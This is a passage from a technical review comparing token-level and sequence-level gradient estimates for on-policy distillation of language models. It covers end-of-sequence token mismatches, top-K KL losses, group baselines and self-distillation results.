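The bounds describe a worst case in which all the terms point in the same direction. Score functions average zero at every position, so in practice the terms largely cancel. If positions were independent with the same statistics, the variance of the token-level estimate would grow linearly with length, and that of the sequence-level estimate would grow cubically. Subtracting the expected sum of the remaining log-ratios as a baseline adds no bias and would reduce the cubic growth to quadratic, but the sequence-level estimate would still be noisier than the token-level one.

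To see the effect on training, Fu and colleagues built a toy problem in which a student with about 4,000 parameters moves a point along a line. In one task the point starts at +2 and should reach −3, and the other is the mirror image. They trained a teacher for each task with reinforcement learning and distilled both into one student, using five values of $\gamma$ and three random seeds. At $\gamma = 0$, the student consistently moved the point toward the target in both tasks. At $\gamma = 1$, the point often drifted in the wrong direction and settled away from the target. In several runs, the gradient variance at $\gamma = 0.75$ or 1 stayed at least ten times as high as at smaller values of $\gamma$.

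Their formula has no baseline, so the experiment shows the drawbacks of the raw sum rather than of sequence-level credit in general. In Tang and Munos's language-model runs, the complete gradient did better, especially with a baseline.

### Token-level rewards on real responses

Fu and colleagues then applied the token-level estimate to mathematics problems, with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the teacher was OpenThinker3-7B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. Most sampled tokens received a negative reward, and the average is unavoidably negative because the expected reward at each position is minus a KL divergence. The few tokens with positive rewards then have a large influence, though some of them are fillers that contribute little to the answer.

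Shao and colleagues measured a similar concentration when they distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The size of a token's gradient is proportional to $|d_t|$ times one minus the student's probability for the token. The 10% of tokens with the largest log-ratios accounted for 75% of the total gradient size. The training loss averages over tokens, which gives each token equal weight, but the tokens still contributed very unequally to the updates.

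Repetition is harder to fix. Once a student has written "wait" several times, the teacher also predicts another "wait", so the log-ratios are close to zero and the token-level estimate barely discourages the loop. Summing over the response would not solve this, because the sum includes the divergence from entering the loop but each further repetition adds almost nothing. Genuine reasoning adds some divergence at nearly every token, so the sequence-level estimate could even penalize the loop less than the reasoning. Both estimates have this problem because the teacher's next-token probabilities are a poor measure of quality on text that the teacher would rarely write.

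Differences in tokenization also distort the rewards. The student may write the tag that opens its reasoning as a bracket, the word "think" and another bracket, while the teacher would split it in the middle of the word. The teacher then gives the student's first bracket a low probability, even though the tag is the same. Excluding such tokens from the loss raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4 to 40.7. Five more correct answers on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 account for 3.3 of those 4.3 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

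### Comparing more than the sampled token

Zhang describes another weakness of learning from a single token. A negative reward lowers the sampled token's probability, but the softmax spreads the freed probability over the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities the student already gave them. The update does not show which token the teacher would have chosen.

The remedy of Fu and colleagues compares the two models on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position. They rescale both models' probabilities so that they add up to 1 within this set, giving $\hat\pi_\theta$ and $\hat q$, and average the KL over all tokens in a group of responses:

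$$L = \frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|} \sum_i \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{i,<t}) \,\|\, \hat q(\cdot \mid x, y_{i,<t})\big).$$

They also restrict the student's sampling to the most probable tokens that together cover 90% of its probability. The table compares this top-K method with the sampled-token loss. Mixed training alternates between mathematics and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and uses a separate teacher for each.

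| Method | Mathematics only | Mixed: mathematics | Mixed: ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 28.2 | 28.2 | 21.9 |
| Sampled token | 36.4 | 34.8 | 90.6 |
| Sampled token, masked | 40.7 | 36.6 | 93.8 |
| Top-K | 41.7 | 41.7 | 95.3 |
| Top-K, masked | 41.5 | 38.6 | 97.7 |
| Teacher | 56.0 | 56.0 | 95.3 |

In mathematics-only training, top-K beats the masked baseline by one point. In mixed training, it leads by 5.1 points without masking and 2.0 points with masking.

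Top-K gives each position a richer signal but is still a token-level loss. Its results also depend on details that are not obvious from the formula. On AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts, the sampled-token loss scored 20.4, Top-K with unrestricted sampling scored 17.7, and Top-K with restricted sampling scored 23.6. Training collapsed without the rescaling. Adding the student's sampled token to the teacher's set raised the mathematics-only average to 42.9 but lowered the mixed-training average to 26.9, below the starting model.

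### When the two models stop differently

The end-of-text token can cause a more damaging mismatch. Pretrained models usually end a text with an end-of-document token, while chat models end a reply with an end-of-turn token. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (September 2026) traced runaway response length to this difference. They distilled the chat model Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaging the sampled-token loss over tokens and limiting each response to 7,168 tokens.

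Suppose the student gives its own end token a probability of 0.8, while the teacher gives that token 0.001 and a different end token 0.95. Both models put most of their probability on ending the response, but the student's token earns a reward of $\log(0.001/0.8)$, or about −6.7. If the two end tokens counted as the same action, the reward would be about 0.17. The student cannot easily learn to use the teacher's token either. Its probability for that token near the end of a response was about $10^{-11}$, so it almost never samples the token and gets no reward for it.

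During training, the student's probability for its own end token fell from about 0.8 to near zero, and many responses ran to the length limit. In three responses that Yang and colleagues examined, the student reached the correct answer after 462 to 1,094 tokens and then continued to 8,192, in one case repeating its final answer 704 times. The redundant text made up 87–94% of these responses.

Yang and colleagues tried four fixes:

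| Fix | Change | Result on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generation stops at either end token | Almost the same growth in length |
| 2 | The teacher's total stopping probability moves to the student's end token | Length much closer to the teacher's |
| 3 | All end tokens count as one stop action in both models | Similar to fix 2 |
| 4 | Fix 2, and the student can sample only one end token | Similar to fix 2 |

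The first fix fails because it changes neither the student's probabilities nor the reward for its usual end token. The third fix doesn't require choosing a preferred token, so Yang and colleagues used it for other model families. It substantially shortened responses from Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, although Llama's remained much longer than the teacher's. The Gemma models list the same end tokens in their settings but usually end their responses with different ones, so comparing settings files would not have revealed the problem.

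Full-vocabulary losses may not help much. Yang and colleagues note that the gradient of this KL weights each token by the student's probability, so a token with probability $10^{-11}$ gets almost no signal. They did not test a full-vocabulary loss.

Stopping can also fail for other reasons. A pretrained checkpoint of K2-Horizon, another open model, already gave the teacher's end token enough probability to sample it, and distillation transferred the teacher's preference. The probability of stopping still collapsed later in training, both with and without fix 3.

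The token-level estimate may contribute to the growth in length that remains. Yang and colleagues compare its expected push on the student's unnormalized score for stopping with that of the complete gradient. At any prefix, the token-level push is lower by

$$\pi_\theta(\text{stop} \mid x, y_{<t})\; C(x, y_{<t}),$$

where $C$ is the expected KL still to come after the next token. The complete gradient charges a continuation for all the disagreement that follows it, and stopping avoids that charge. With a stopping probability of 0.2 and a KL of 3 after any continuation, $C$ is 2.4 and the difference is 0.48. It disappears as the student approaches the teacher, which fits runs in which length first rose and then fell. Yang and colleagues offer it as a plausible contributor and did not train with the complete gradient to check.

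Distillation can also keep responses short when the teacher is concise. In *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a running average of the model's own recent weights as the teacher on problems the model already solved, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the rest. Responses to easy problems went from 19.0% longer than the shortest equally accurate reference to 3.7% shorter.

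### Sequence-level credit with a group baseline

The case for sequence-level credit improved in October 2026. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GR-OPD*, give each response one score and apply it to every token:

$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_{t} \gamma^{\,t-1} (-d_t)}{\sum_{t} \gamma^{\,t-1}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.99 .$$

This discount counts from the start of the response, whereas the discount in $\hat g_\gamma$ counts from each token. Training directly on $S$ failed in all five pairs of Qwen3 models that Wang and colleagues tested. Accuracy rose briefly and then fell, while responses approached the length limit. They then subtracted most of the group's mean score from each score and divided by the group's standard deviation, much as GRPO does with rewards. This method beat token-level distillation in all five pairs. In two pairs where teacher and student reason in a similar style, the margins were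 10.9 and 11.5 points. The method also stayed stable when the styles were mismatched, while token-level distillation collapsed.

These gains are large, but they do not come from an unbiased KL gradient. The proof in *GR-OPD* covers the raw sum of log-ratios, while the method averages, discounts and rescales. In a long response, the first 460 tokens hold 99% of the weight in $S$. Yet the teacher's scores separated correct from incorrect answers best when they covered the first 1,500 to 3,000 tokens. The comparison within a group may therefore matter more than the credit for distant tokens.

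*β-OPSD* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the discounted sum from each token onward and reports gains of up to 9.16 points over token-level distillation. It also replaces the teacher with a gradual blend of the teacher and reference model, so the full gain can't be attributed to the discounted sum alone. The paper describes $\gamma = 1$ as the exact sequence-level gradient, but its loss divides by response length, so the two are not equal.

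### A biased estimate that trained best

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, reached a different conclusion in January 2026. Their teacher is the student's own model with a worked demonstration added to its prompt. They compared three gradient estimates:

- the token-level estimate from the sampled token
- a per-token estimate that sums over the whole vocabulary
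- an unbiased estimate that adds the effect of each token on later KL terms

The second version trained most stably and gave the best results, although it is biased for the response-level KL. The sampled-token version was noisier and controlled KL less well, and the unbiased version gave no measurable improvement despite its extra computation. The paper gives no scores for this comparison. It is also inconsistent about the loss, since the main text says that KL in the other direction worked best in practice.

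Several differences could explain why the complete gradient helped Tang and Munos but not Shenfeld and colleagues. Tang and Munos used a much larger model as the teacher, so the teacher and student probably disagreed a great deal about later text, which the token-level estimate ignores. Shenfeld and colleagues used a copy of the student with a demonstration in its prompt, which stays much closer to the student. On a tool-use task, they measured a KL of 0.68 between the model with and without the demonstration, about half the distance that ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations produced. Their teacher's weights also followed a running average of the student's, so the target moved with the student.

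The token-level alternatives also differed. Summing over the vocabulary removes the noise of sampling one token at each position, but the token-level estimates of Fu and Wang and their colleagues kept that noise. Shenfeld and colleagues sampled one response per prompt in their main experiments, so they could not use the group baseline that made sequence-level credit work in *GR-OPD*. Tang and Munos measured success by the KL itself, while the other groups used task accuracy, which can improve without a closer match to the teacher.
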